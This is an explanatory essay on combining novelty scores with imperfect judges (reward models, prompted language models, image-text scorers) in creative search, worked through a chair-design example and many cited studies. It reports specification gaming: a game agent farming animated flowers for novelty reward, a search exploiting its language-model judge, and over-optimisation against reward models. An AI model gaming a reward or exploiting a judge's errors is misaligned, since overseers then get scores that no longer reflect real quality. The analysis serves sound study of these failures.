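Two invented error formulas that satisfy the definition, ℓ(t, T) = T - t and ℓ(t, T) = T - t/2, show the difference. Under the first, people who have seen every earlier chair always have an error of 1 on the next one, so the company could keep them at the peak of the curve indefinitely. Under the second, their error is 6 on the 11th chair and 51 on the 101st. The chairs get stranger faster than people get used to them, so the error eventually passes the peak.

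The definition also doesn't require that anyone want the chairs. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, and treat those as interesting. A sequence of increasingly ingenious chairs could qualify even if nobody could sit on them, so the company would still need a judge.

### The agent that watched flowers

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their designers did not expect. In one, a programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which a player has to travel a long way between rewards. To encourage exploration, Whidden's program compared the screen at every step with shrunken copies of earlier screens. If none matched within a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and stored a copy of the new screen.

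The agent soon found its way out of the first room. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. These movements kept combining into screens that the program had not stored. Ten independent moving parts with four positions each would give more than a million different screens.

Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. To see why this works, suppose two views of the same flowers differ by 3 units and two different places differ by 30. With a threshold of 1, the agent earns a reward for both kinds of change, but with a threshold of 10, it earns one only for reaching a different place.

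The fix works only if the meaningless differences are smaller than the ones that matter. In pictures of chairs they may not be, since a change in lighting can alter more of the picture than a missing armrest does. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that perceived only which objects were present would not have been misled by the flowers, but might have found another endless source of variety among the objects.

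### Rare wording and creative writing

Saakyan and colleagues compared surprise with the judgments of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half from language models. For selected phrases, they recorded whether the phrase made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context and whether it was novel. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The writers provided 8,618 sets of ratings.

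Writers were more likely to find rare wording creative, with each increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubling the odds. Yet among the phrases in the top quarter for perplexity, only about 9% of the ratings were "creative". This is slightly better than picking phrases at random, since the writers marked about 7% of all phrases as novel.

The score also missed good phrases. About a quarter of the creative ones had below-average perplexity, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only common words and depends on the story around it.

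For human writing, rare wording had no detectable effect on whether a phrase fitted its context. For two openly available language models, each standard deviation increase in perplexity lowered the odds of fitting, by 16% in the older model and 38% in the newer one. A smaller test with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 also found a drop, but it was not statistically significant. One of GPT-5's rarest phrases described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", which did not fit its passage. A search that rewards a language model for rare wording could therefore collect many phrases that don't fit, unless a judge removes them.

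### What each kind of judge learns from

A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of chairs gives each chair a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they account for the choices as well as possible, usually under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If chairs A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

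The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions. A reward model can therefore learn that one chair is better than another without learning whether either is acceptable, and the company still needs some direct ratings to set the passing score. The same method can teach robots, with people comparing short video clips of a robot's behaviour. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers who did this warned that the results are only as good as the evaluators' sense of which behaviour looks right.

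A prompted language model needs no ratings from the company. Someone writes instructions defining what is acceptable, and the model returns a score or picks one of two candidates. Its information about taste comes from its training text and any human feedback its developer used. The company can change the instructions quickly, but nothing ensures that the scores match what potential buyers of the chairs would accept.

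For pictures, the company could use an image-text model. Developers train these on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings. The judge's score is then the similarity between the chair's embedding u and the embedding v of a phrase such as "a beautiful chair":

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This kind of model has learned which words accompany which pictures. A high score means the picture resembles others that people describe with similar captions, which is only indirect evidence that anyone would like the chair. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish measures of whether a picture matches its text from measures of which pictures people prefer.

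### How often judges agree with readers

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of fiction on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Random guessing would give 50% agreement with the screenwriters.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Their reward model, which writes an analysis before choosing | 68.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 62.0% |
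| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% |
| Ordinary reward model trained on comparisons | 54.1% |

With 500 pairs, a result of 54.1% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the ordinary reward model may have done no better than chance.

Li and colleagues trained the best model in two stages. First, they had a stronger language model analyse more than 4,000 pairs of stories that screenwriters had labelled. They kept about 1,400 pairs on which its verdict matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first, and trained their own model to imitate the analyses. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs on which several large language models agreed, so the judge's preferences come partly from other language models.

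Even this judge disagreed with the screenwriters on almost one pair in three. A better model might not avoid all of these disagreements, since screenwriters also disagree with one another.

Saakyan and colleagues set a harder task, in which models had to find the phrases that the professional writers had marked. They scored the answers with F1, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model finds most of the marked phrases and flags few others. GPT-5 scored about 41 at finding novel phrases, compared with 10 for random selection, and about 14 at finding phrases that did not fit their context, compared with 2. The second score is still poor, and much of judging acceptability is finding what is wrong with a candidate.

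They then checked whether GPT-5's counts of novel and ill-fitting phrases predicted which of two passages people preferred. Expert writers tended to prefer passages in which GPT-5 found more novel phrases (p = 0.014), but its counts of ill-fitting phrases did not predict their choices (p = 0.83). Users of a public website for comparing language models tended to prefer passages with fewer ill-fitting phrases (p = 0.02), while the link with novelty was weaker (p = 0.054).

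GPT-5's judgments of awkward writing may therefore be closer to the public's than to the experts'. But some of the difference may come from the texts, because the experts compared imitations of famous authors by people and by language models, while the website's users compared writing by two language models.

### Judges of research ideas

Many studies of judged novelty concern research ideas, because systems that generate ideas often use a language model to filter them. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared language models with human experts on 1,381 ideas. The models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but the models' novelty scores differed considerably from the experts' scores. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

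Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave language models the background papers behind a published study and asked for five new research questions. They also used a language model to reconstruct the study's own question. Two language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and two human experts, who did not know where each question came from, then assessed which questions were less obvious. In a sample of 50 cases, the two judge models found GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the study's in 82% and 52% of cases. The experts favoured the study's question in 78% and 56%.

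The design exaggerates how much the judges favored GPT-5.5's questions, because it counts a win for GPT-5.5 if any of its five questions outscores the authors' single one. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would give GPT-5.5 the win five times out of six, or 83%. But this cannot explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions even to GPT-5.5's best.

The table shows how often each pair of evaluators gave the same verdict (a win for either side or a tie). The last column shows how often they would have agreed if each had kept its own proportions of wins, losses and ties but given them in random order.

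| Evaluators | Same verdict | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

The judges agreed with any given expert at most about four percentage points more often than chance. The experts did not agree closely with each other either, so a company that hired one expert to check its judge would get a noisy answer.

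The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow, like small adjustments to a background paper. A novelty score based on embedding distance would have missed this and ranked the authors' questions as less novel, because they were on average closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini specifically whether each question stayed too close to its sources, it rated the authors' questions as broader, but its answers about novelty did not reflect this difference.

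Jiang compared the judged novelty of ideas with the later success of matching papers. A language model produced 100 ideas with access only to papers from before June 2023, and another 100 without access to any papers. Jiang matched each idea to papers from the following 30 months and scored it by the citations and publication venue of its most successful match. In the first set, ideas that a judge had rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation -0.29). In the second set, the correlation was -0.14, which was not statistically significant.

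An idea that matches no later paper scores zero, so the method penalises ideas that nobody else had, as Jiang acknowledges. This scoring rule causes some of the negative correlation. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. The study shows that a high novelty rating doesn't indicate that researchers will soon pursue an idea, but it can't show whether the idea was bad.

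People also misjudge ideas they have only read about. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reviews an experiment in which more than 100 language researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. When a follow-up study carried the ideas out, the AI-generated ones scored significantly lower than the human ones.

### Small changes that reverse a verdict

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, examined how much a judge's answer depends on its setup. They took papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and kept only the extremes. Papers in the novel group had ratings in the top tenth of their field, and most reviewers praised their originality while none disputed it. Papers in the other group had ratings in the bottom tenth and the opposite reviews. Although such groups should be easy to tell apart, six language models judging one idea at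 a time scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 on a version of F1 that gives both groups equal weight.

In another test, the judges had to choose between a novel human idea and one that an older language model had written in a single attempt. Every pair was labeled on the assumption that the human idea was more novel. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the label every time.

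One version of the prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting this statement lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Each verdict combined six answers, three with the ideas in each order, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the change. The changed verdicts reveal errors even if the labels are unreliable, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

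Other changes had effects that were hard to predict:

- **Model:** On pairs of human ideas, the same deletion cost Claude Opus 4.6 about 21 points and GPT-5.4 only 7. On pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was the more sensitive of the two.
- **Comparison:** Removing the definition of novelty from the prompt generally made judges worse at comparing two ideas, but it helped some of them to judge single ideas.
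- **Format:** Rewriting each idea as a purpose and a mechanism cost GPT-5.4 about 8 points on single ideas when the set included generated ones, and made little difference to four of the other five judges.

Giving the judges related papers helped some of them, by up to 16 points, and hurt others. One judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but when given separate papers on each, it rejected the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. Two programs built specifically to assess novelty scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

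Sternlicht and colleagues also used judges to compare the output of two idea generators. Changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. A company that compared two chair generators this way might change its choice after rewording the prompt.

### Less evidence where novelty is higher

All of these judges learned from things that already exist, such as rated chairs, captioned pictures and published text, and some candidates resemble more of those examples than others do. Suppose ratings of similar chairs have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average rating of 100 similar chairs then has a standard error of about 2/√100, or 0.2 points. With only four similar chairs, the standard error is about 1 point. If no rated chair resembles the candidate, the judge has to extrapolate from chairs that differ from it in ways that may matter.

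One way to measure how little evidence the judge has about a candidate is to average the distances from it to the nearest rated chairs. This is Lehman and Stanley's novelty formula, with rated chairs in place of the archive. If the company began its archive with the same designs it paid people to rate, the two scores are identical at the start, so the chairs ranked most novel are also the ones the judge has the least evidence about.

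A judge with little evidence about one-piece chairs can still be right about them, because such a chair may share its curves and materials with many rated chairs, and a good model can use those similarities. Sternlicht and colleagues offer some evidence that judges do worse on unfamiliar material. When the judges compared two ideas, changes to the set-up caused large shifts far more often if one of the ideas was machine-generated, and two of the judges declared about twice as many ties. But by the researchers' own labels, the generated ideas were less novel than the human ideas they were compared with, so this is evidence about an unfamiliar source of ideas rather than about high novelty. When the judges assessed one idea at a time, they were just as unstable on human ideas as on generated ones. To find out how its own judge handles one-piece chairs, the company would have to ask people to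 rate some.

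## Five ways to combine a novelty score with a judge

Once the company has a novelty score and a judge, it must decide what to do with a chair that does well on one and badly on the other. Researchers have handled such candidates in at least five ways, each of which leads the search toward different candidates.

An invented trade-off between novelty and approval makes the five methods easier to compare. Suppose each chair has a novelty n from 0 to 1 and an approval a, which is the judge's rating rescaled to the same range, so that the passing score of 5 becomes 0.5. Suppose also that the highest possible approval at novelty n is 1 - n². A plain chair can then reach 1, a chair of novelty 0.5 can reach 0.75, and the strangest chairs get 0. Most chairs score below these maximums, because a chair can be bad at any level of novelty.

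Real ratings often conflict in this way. When people rated ideas for new uses of everyday objects in *CreativityNeuro* (2026), more original ideas tended to get lower ratings for usefulness (a correlation of -0.49).

### A pass-or-fail filter

Lehman and Stanley added a filter to novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They argued that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and that evolution keeps discovering new ways to meet them. Their algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, gives a candidate its usual novelty score if it passes a test and zero if it fails. With the company's judge as the test, the score is

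$$S(x) = \begin{cases} n(x) & \text{if } a(x) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test can be almost anything. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world called Chromaria, where a creature may reproduce only if it plants itself somewhere with colours similar to its own.

Once a chair passes the filter, its approval no longer matters. A chair with novelty 0.6 and approval 0.51 beats one with novelty 0.5 and approval 0.75. The highest-scoring chair has novelty √0.5, or about 0.71, and approval of exactly 0.5. The filter therefore pushes the search to the edge of what the judge accepts, where a slight overestimate of approval is enough to let in a bad chair. This would happen even if approval peaked at a moderate level of novelty.

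The archive works against this pull. As chairs accumulate near the edge, new chairs there score lower, so the search also fills gaps in the interior. But when designs vary in many ways, little of the accepted region is interior. If the region is a ball, the outer tenth of its radius contains 19% of the area in two dimensions and 88% of the volume in twenty.

A filter also gives the search no guidance until a chair passes, because every failing chair scores zero. The company can avoid this by starting from chairs that people already accept.

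Brant and Stanley went further in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) and dropped the novelty score. They evolved mazes alongside agents that had to solve them. An agent could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could reproduce if an agent solved it. A single run produced a wide variety of mazes and successful routes through them.

### Adding and multiplying the scores

A weighted sum lets a chair make up for low approval with high novelty:

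$$S = w\,n + (1-w)\,a$$

On the invented trade-off, the best chair has novelty w/(2(1 - w)), where w is the weight on novelty. With equal weights, the best chair has novelty 0.5 and approval 0.75. If the company raises the weight on novelty to 60%, the best chair has novelty 0.75 and approval 0.44, which is below the passing score. At two-thirds, the best chair has no approval at all. Switching to an embedding that produces larger distances has the same effect as raising the weight, so the company would have to choose the weight again after each switch.

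A sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose the generator produces a copy of an existing chair (novelty 0, approval 1), a heap of splinters (novelty 1, approval 0) and a decent three-legged chair (novelty 0.4, approval 0.55). With equal weights, the copy and the splinters each score 0.5 and the three-legged chair scores 0.475. With any other weights, the copy or the splinters comes first.

One option is to keep the two scores separate. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes novelty search with local competition, an algorithm that treats novelty and quality as separate objectives. An algorithm of this type keeps a candidate unless another one beats it on both, so all three chairs would survive. This one also measures quality by counting how many of a candidate's nearest neighbours perform worse. In an early experiment with simulated creatures, slow, heavy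 four-legged walkers did not have to compete with fast, light hoppers, and the final population contained 1,000 different species.

Multiplying the two scores is more common in recent work on language models. The copy and the splinters both score 0, and the three-legged chair scores highest, at 0.22. Doubling every novelty score doesn't change the ranking. On the invented trade-off, the best chair has a novelty of 0.58 and an approval of 0.67.

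*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) and *CreativeBench* (2026), which tests models that write computer programs, both define creativity as novelty times quality. In *CreativeBench*, a single program's quality is 1 if it runs correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so multiplying by quality is the same as filtering out programs that fail.

When approval is a matter of degree, multiplying it by novelty doesn't guarantee that the winner is acceptable. The judge would reject a chair with novelty 0.8 and approval 0.36, but its score of 0.29 beats the three-legged chair's.

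Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, show how far quality can fall when it is multiplied by a novelty score. They trained a small language model on open-ended prompts, rewarding each answer for its quality multiplied by its distance from other answers to the same prompt. Repeating the training with an extra reward for moving away from the original model's answers raised diversity from 26 to 34 out of 100 but lowered quality from 87.5 to 77.3. When they sampled 64 answers per prompt during training instead of 8, quality fell further, to 69.1, and the number of distinct answers in a test batch of 64 fell from 33.4 to 24.5.

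The shape of the quality factor may be partly responsible. Albalak and colleagues passed the judge's raw score q through a logistic curve centred on -5:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q+5)}}$$

Q is 0.5 at q = -5, 0.993 at q = 0 and 0.99995 at q = 5. If an answer's raw score drops from 5 to 0, it loses less than 1% of its reward, which a 1% increase in distance offsets. Well above the threshold, this product behaves almost like a filter.

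Albalak and colleagues have a different explanation, which they call the creative paradox. Rewarding a model for a creative answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, which is then no longer new. They therefore leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write it a short hint for each prompt. When a prompt asked for a time traveller's first impression of a new era, the hint was to focus on one object that shouldn't exist there.

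With these hints, the model gave an average of 22.8 distinct answers that passed thresholds for both quality and novelty in each batch of 64. Training the model directly on the product gave 7.6. Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, which also multiplies diversity and quality, gave 16.4 when Albalak and colleagues added the same reward for moving away from the original answers. The hints reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, since quality still fell from 90.5 for the original model to 85.7.

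### A reward that peaks in the middle

Rob Saunders and John Gero built the inverted-U curve into the reward. *A Curious Design Agent* (2001) describes their program for exploring the looping patterns that a simulated Spirograph can draw. The program measures how novel each pattern is and uses that to decide what to draw next. In their curious agents, interest is the difference between two rising curves, one for reward and one for aversion, as in Berlyne's theory. They later put many such agents into artificial societies, as in *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001).

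A simple version uses the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

$$H(n) = s\big(10(n-0.3)\big) - s\big(10(n-0.7)\big)$$

| Novelty | Rising reward | Rising aversion | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Reward rises fastest at n = 0.3 and aversion at n = 0.7. At n = 0.5 both rise at the same rate, so H peaks there, and a search that maximises H avoids both extremes. Both curves level off at 1, so the strangest chairs score close to zero but never below it, whereas in Berlyne's theory they would be unpleasant.

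*Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* uses the curve's output as the reward for characters in computer games. Its novelty score depends on habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated event. An event with a novelty of 0.9 at first gives the character a reward of 0.12. As the character gets used to the event, the reward rises to 0.76 at a novelty of 0.5, then falls back to 0.12 at a novelty of 0.1. The aim is to hold the character's attention long enough for it to learn something, then let it move on.

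The table compares the best chairs under the invented trade-off.

| Design | Novelty of the best chair | Its approval |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a passing score of 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum with 60% weight on novelty | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Hump-shaped reward | 0.50 | Anything from 0 to 0.75 |

The equal-weight sum and the hump happen to favour the same level of novelty. At that level, the sum selects the chair that the judge likes best, but the hump gives every chair the same reward. The hump's only information about taste is the two numbers 0.3 and 0.7.

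### Distance without direction

Two equally novel chairs can differ from familiar designs in different ways. One might reach n = 0.5 because its seat curves up into its back, and another because two of its legs are missing. The hump gives both a score of 0.76.

The number of directions grows very quickly with the number of features. Suppose an embedding describes each chair with a list of numbers, and the company changes a typical chair by raising or lowering each number by the same small amount. With two numbers there are four possible results, all equally far from the original. With 20 there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, and ratings for 3,000 chairs would cover at most 0.3% of these directions. Image embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, so the same ratings would cover a far smaller share.

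A judge can make up for some of the missing ratings by learning from chairs with similar features. The hump can't do this because its only input is the distance. If most of the available directions lead to broken chairs, a search guided by H alone will mostly find broken chairs of moderate novelty.

Aiming for moderate novelty doesn't keep the search close to its starting point either. Suppose novelty is the distance to the nearest archived chair, and the ideal is 0.5. The search can move in a straight line, adding each chair 0.5 beyond the last. The tenth chair is then 5 units from the original designs, although every chair had the ideal novelty when the search found it.

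If the company brings the judge back in by multiplying H by approval, the chair with missing legs scores badly, and the best chair on the invented trade-off has novelty of about 0.45 and approval of 0.80. Creative Adversarial Networks similarly combine a reward for pictures that depart from known styles with a check that they still look like art. But the search then depends on the judge being right in directions where it may have seen no examples.

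### The best candidate of each kind

The company could also name the directions it cares about. It might sort chairs by how curved they are and by how many parts they have, with five levels of each, and keep the best chair in each of the 25 combinations. This is quality-diversity search. A common version, MAP-Elites, stores its candidates in a grid and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored candidate at random.
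2. Alter a copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's quality and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it is better than the current occupant.

If the search finds a better one-piece chair, the new one replaces the old one. A novelty score would count the new chair as a near-copy and might discard it. There is also no single optimum, because a curved chair never competes with a straight one. But the grid has no minimum rating, so if the shoe chair, rated 3, is the only chair in its cell, it stays there until the search finds a better one for that cell. The company would need to add a filter to keep it out.

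*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for most of this work. In one test, the search started from three examples and had to produce varied short stories about a spy and a politician. One language model read a few stored stories and wrote a similar one. Another was asked whether the result was a good story on the topic, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the quality score. Answers to similar questions were used to place the story on a scale from romance to horror or from a happy ending to a tragic one.

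After 2,000 rounds, the grid's total quality, as the language model scored it, was significantly higher than that of any simpler method. The difference was much smaller when people rated the stories. On the human measure of quality and variety, the grid search scored 0.772 and repeated sampling from fixed examples scored 0.767, but the grid search had a lower average quality rating (3.90 compared with 4.13). The raters were the researchers and some of their colleagues, who did not know which method had produced each story.

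In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote and judged poems in five forms and five tones. The grid search scored 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without search. Because GPT-4 did the scoring, this result is weak evidence of whether people would prefer the poems.

Bradley and colleagues suspected that the search had sometimes exploited the judge. The judge's scores mostly agreed with people's, but they agreed less on stories it scored between 0.995 and 1. The choice of scales also caused problems. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

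The grid method depends on a judge that can sort candidates reliably. In *Evolve to Inspire*, Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) tried it on pictures and found that image-reading language models could not consistently spot new images or put them in the right cells. The researchers instead used novelty search, measuring distances between image embeddings while a language model rewrote the prompts. By one estimate, this produced an effective number of different images of 3.60, compared with 1.80 for the grid method. About one image in 100 strayed from the subject of the original prompt, and the researchers suggest penalizing this.

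Grids also become unmanageable as the company adds more features. With ten levels per feature, two features give 100 cells and seven give 10 million. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace the cells with a penalty for similarity. If candidate i has quality fᵢ and its features put it at position bᵢ, their algorithm maximises

$$\sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

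Two identical chairs of quality 1 have a total score of 2 - 1 = 1, so the duplicate adds nothing. If they are a distance γ apart, the total is 1.63, and at 2γ it is 1.98. The formula is a kind of weighted sum in which γ sets how far apart chairs must be before the penalty becomes negligible. The penalty is smaller for poor candidates, so they can improve first and spread out later. The company still has to choose the features.

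In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model also makes that choice. It determines what counts as success at a task, how to score quality and which differences between solutions matter. The experiments count successes using conditions that experts wrote, so a mistake in the model's definition of success should show up in the results.

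### Choosing what to try next

In OMNI, a language model judges tasks before the agent practises them, whereas the judge in the other designs scores finished candidates. The agent's record shows which tasks it can learn.

To measure what is learnable, Zhang and colleagues keep two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that responds quickly to new results and one that responds slowly. The gap between them is the agent's learning progress. (They also adjust the averages to give more weight to tasks with low success rates.) If the quick average is 0.35 and the slow one is 0.20, the gap is 0.15. The gap is zero for a task that the agent always completes or always fails, so learning progress tends to be highest for tasks of middling difficulty. A hump-shaped reward also favors these tasks, but it assumes where the peak is, while this program measures it. The peak also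 moves, because a task loses its weight once the agent has mastered it.

The language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and labels other tasks as interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, then picks tasks in proportion to their weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. If every learnable task had the same learning progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the language model and 99.4% with it.

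| How the program picked tasks | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it rarely practised them, perhaps because collecting one piece of wood is most of what it takes to collect five. The language model's labels worked almost as well as perfect ones. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and most people would probably agree that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about cases where people would disagree.

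A fixed list of tasks eventually runs out, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent new tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2025), by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, extended the approach by also generating the environments as code. *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on JavaScript games written by language models.

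Here, if the judge mistakes a dull task for an interesting one, the agent wastes practice time, but no bad chair enters an archive. But the judge assesses only the description of a task, not how the agent does it. An agent that learns to fetch a knife by knocking everything else off the counter has still completed an interesting task, unless the code that checks for success also checks the counter's condition.

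## What search does to a judge that makes mistakes

All these methods sometimes accept bad candidates, because no judge is always right. The number of bad chairs they accept depends partly on the judge's error rates and partly on how many good chairs there were to find.

### When good chairs are rare

Take all the chairs at one level of novelty. Let a be the share that people would accept, t the judge's true-acceptance rate (the share of acceptable chairs it accepts) and f its false-acceptance rate. The judge correctly accepts a fraction at of the chairs and wrongly accepts a fraction (1 - a)f. The share of accepted chairs that are truly acceptable is therefore

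$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 chairs when t is 0.9 and f is 0.05.

| Share people would accept (a) | Good chairs accepted | Bad chairs accepted | Good share of accepted chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 45 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 9 | about 50 | 0.15 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, so the results get worse only because good chairs become rarer. To get back to 0.95 in the last row, the judge would have to wrongly accept only about one bad chair in 2,000, instead of one in 20.

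The ratings of new uses for everyday objects in *CreativityNeuro* suggest that *a* could fall that far as novelty rises. Ten people recruited online rated each idea, and usefulness was negatively correlated with originality and even more so with surprise (-0.64). The researchers also strengthened the connections that mattered most for creative prompts in the language models that wrote the ideas, which made the models more original but lowered the usefulness ratings.

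The correlation of -0.49 between originality and usefulness gives a rough estimate of a if we assume that both ratings follow bell curves and that people accept any idea of at least average usefulness. They would then accept 50% of ideas of average originality, 13% of ideas two standard deviations above average, and 1.2% of ideas four standard deviations above. The last figure is an extrapolation, since few of the rated ideas can have been that original. People may also accept a chair for reasons other than usefulness.

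The false-acceptance rate, f, probably rises with novelty too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that many reward models get worse on questions and formats unlike those in their training data. When a is 0.1, raising f from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the good share from 0.67 to 0.33. When a is 0.01 and f is 0.3, the good share is 0.03.

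### When the search learns which errors pay

So far the judge has been sorting a random sample of chairs, but a real search uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to make next.

Suppose people would accept 10% of the first batch, and the judge accepts nine in ten of those. Another 4.5% of the batch are bad chairs in flattering light, which the judge always accepts. The remaining 85.5% are bad chairs that it always rejects. Across the whole batch, t is still 0.9 and f is still 0.05. After each round, the generator fills the next batch with variations on the chairs that passed. Variations on good chairs are also good, and variations on bad chairs in flattering light are also bad and in flattering light.

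| Rounds completed | Share of the batch the judge accepts | Share people would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 93% | 67% |
| 8 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 98% | 21% |
| 30 | 99% | 9% |

The first round improves the batch a great deal by removing most of the bad chairs. But the only bad chairs left are ones the judge accepts, so its false-acceptance rate on the search's output jumps from 5% to 100%. After that, the well-lit bad chairs slowly replace the good ones, because they always pass while a good chair fails one time in ten. By round 30 the batch is slightly worse than the starting batch, although the judge's acceptance rate has risen throughout.

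A novelty score would not prevent this. The variations can have new shapes each time, as long as they keep the lighting.

### Over-optimisation

The judge's score keeps rising while true quality rises and then falls, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those pairs to train other reward models, mostly much smaller, as judges. They then optimised answers against these judges and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

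They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the new output and the original output. This is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n, they calculated it as log n - (n - 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed

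$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α measures the early gain from following the judge, and β measures how quickly that gain disappears. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. The true score there is 1.00, compared with 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

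Random error in the judge can't explain the decline. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of quality. When the variances are equal, half of each extra point is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the judge is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it learned from.

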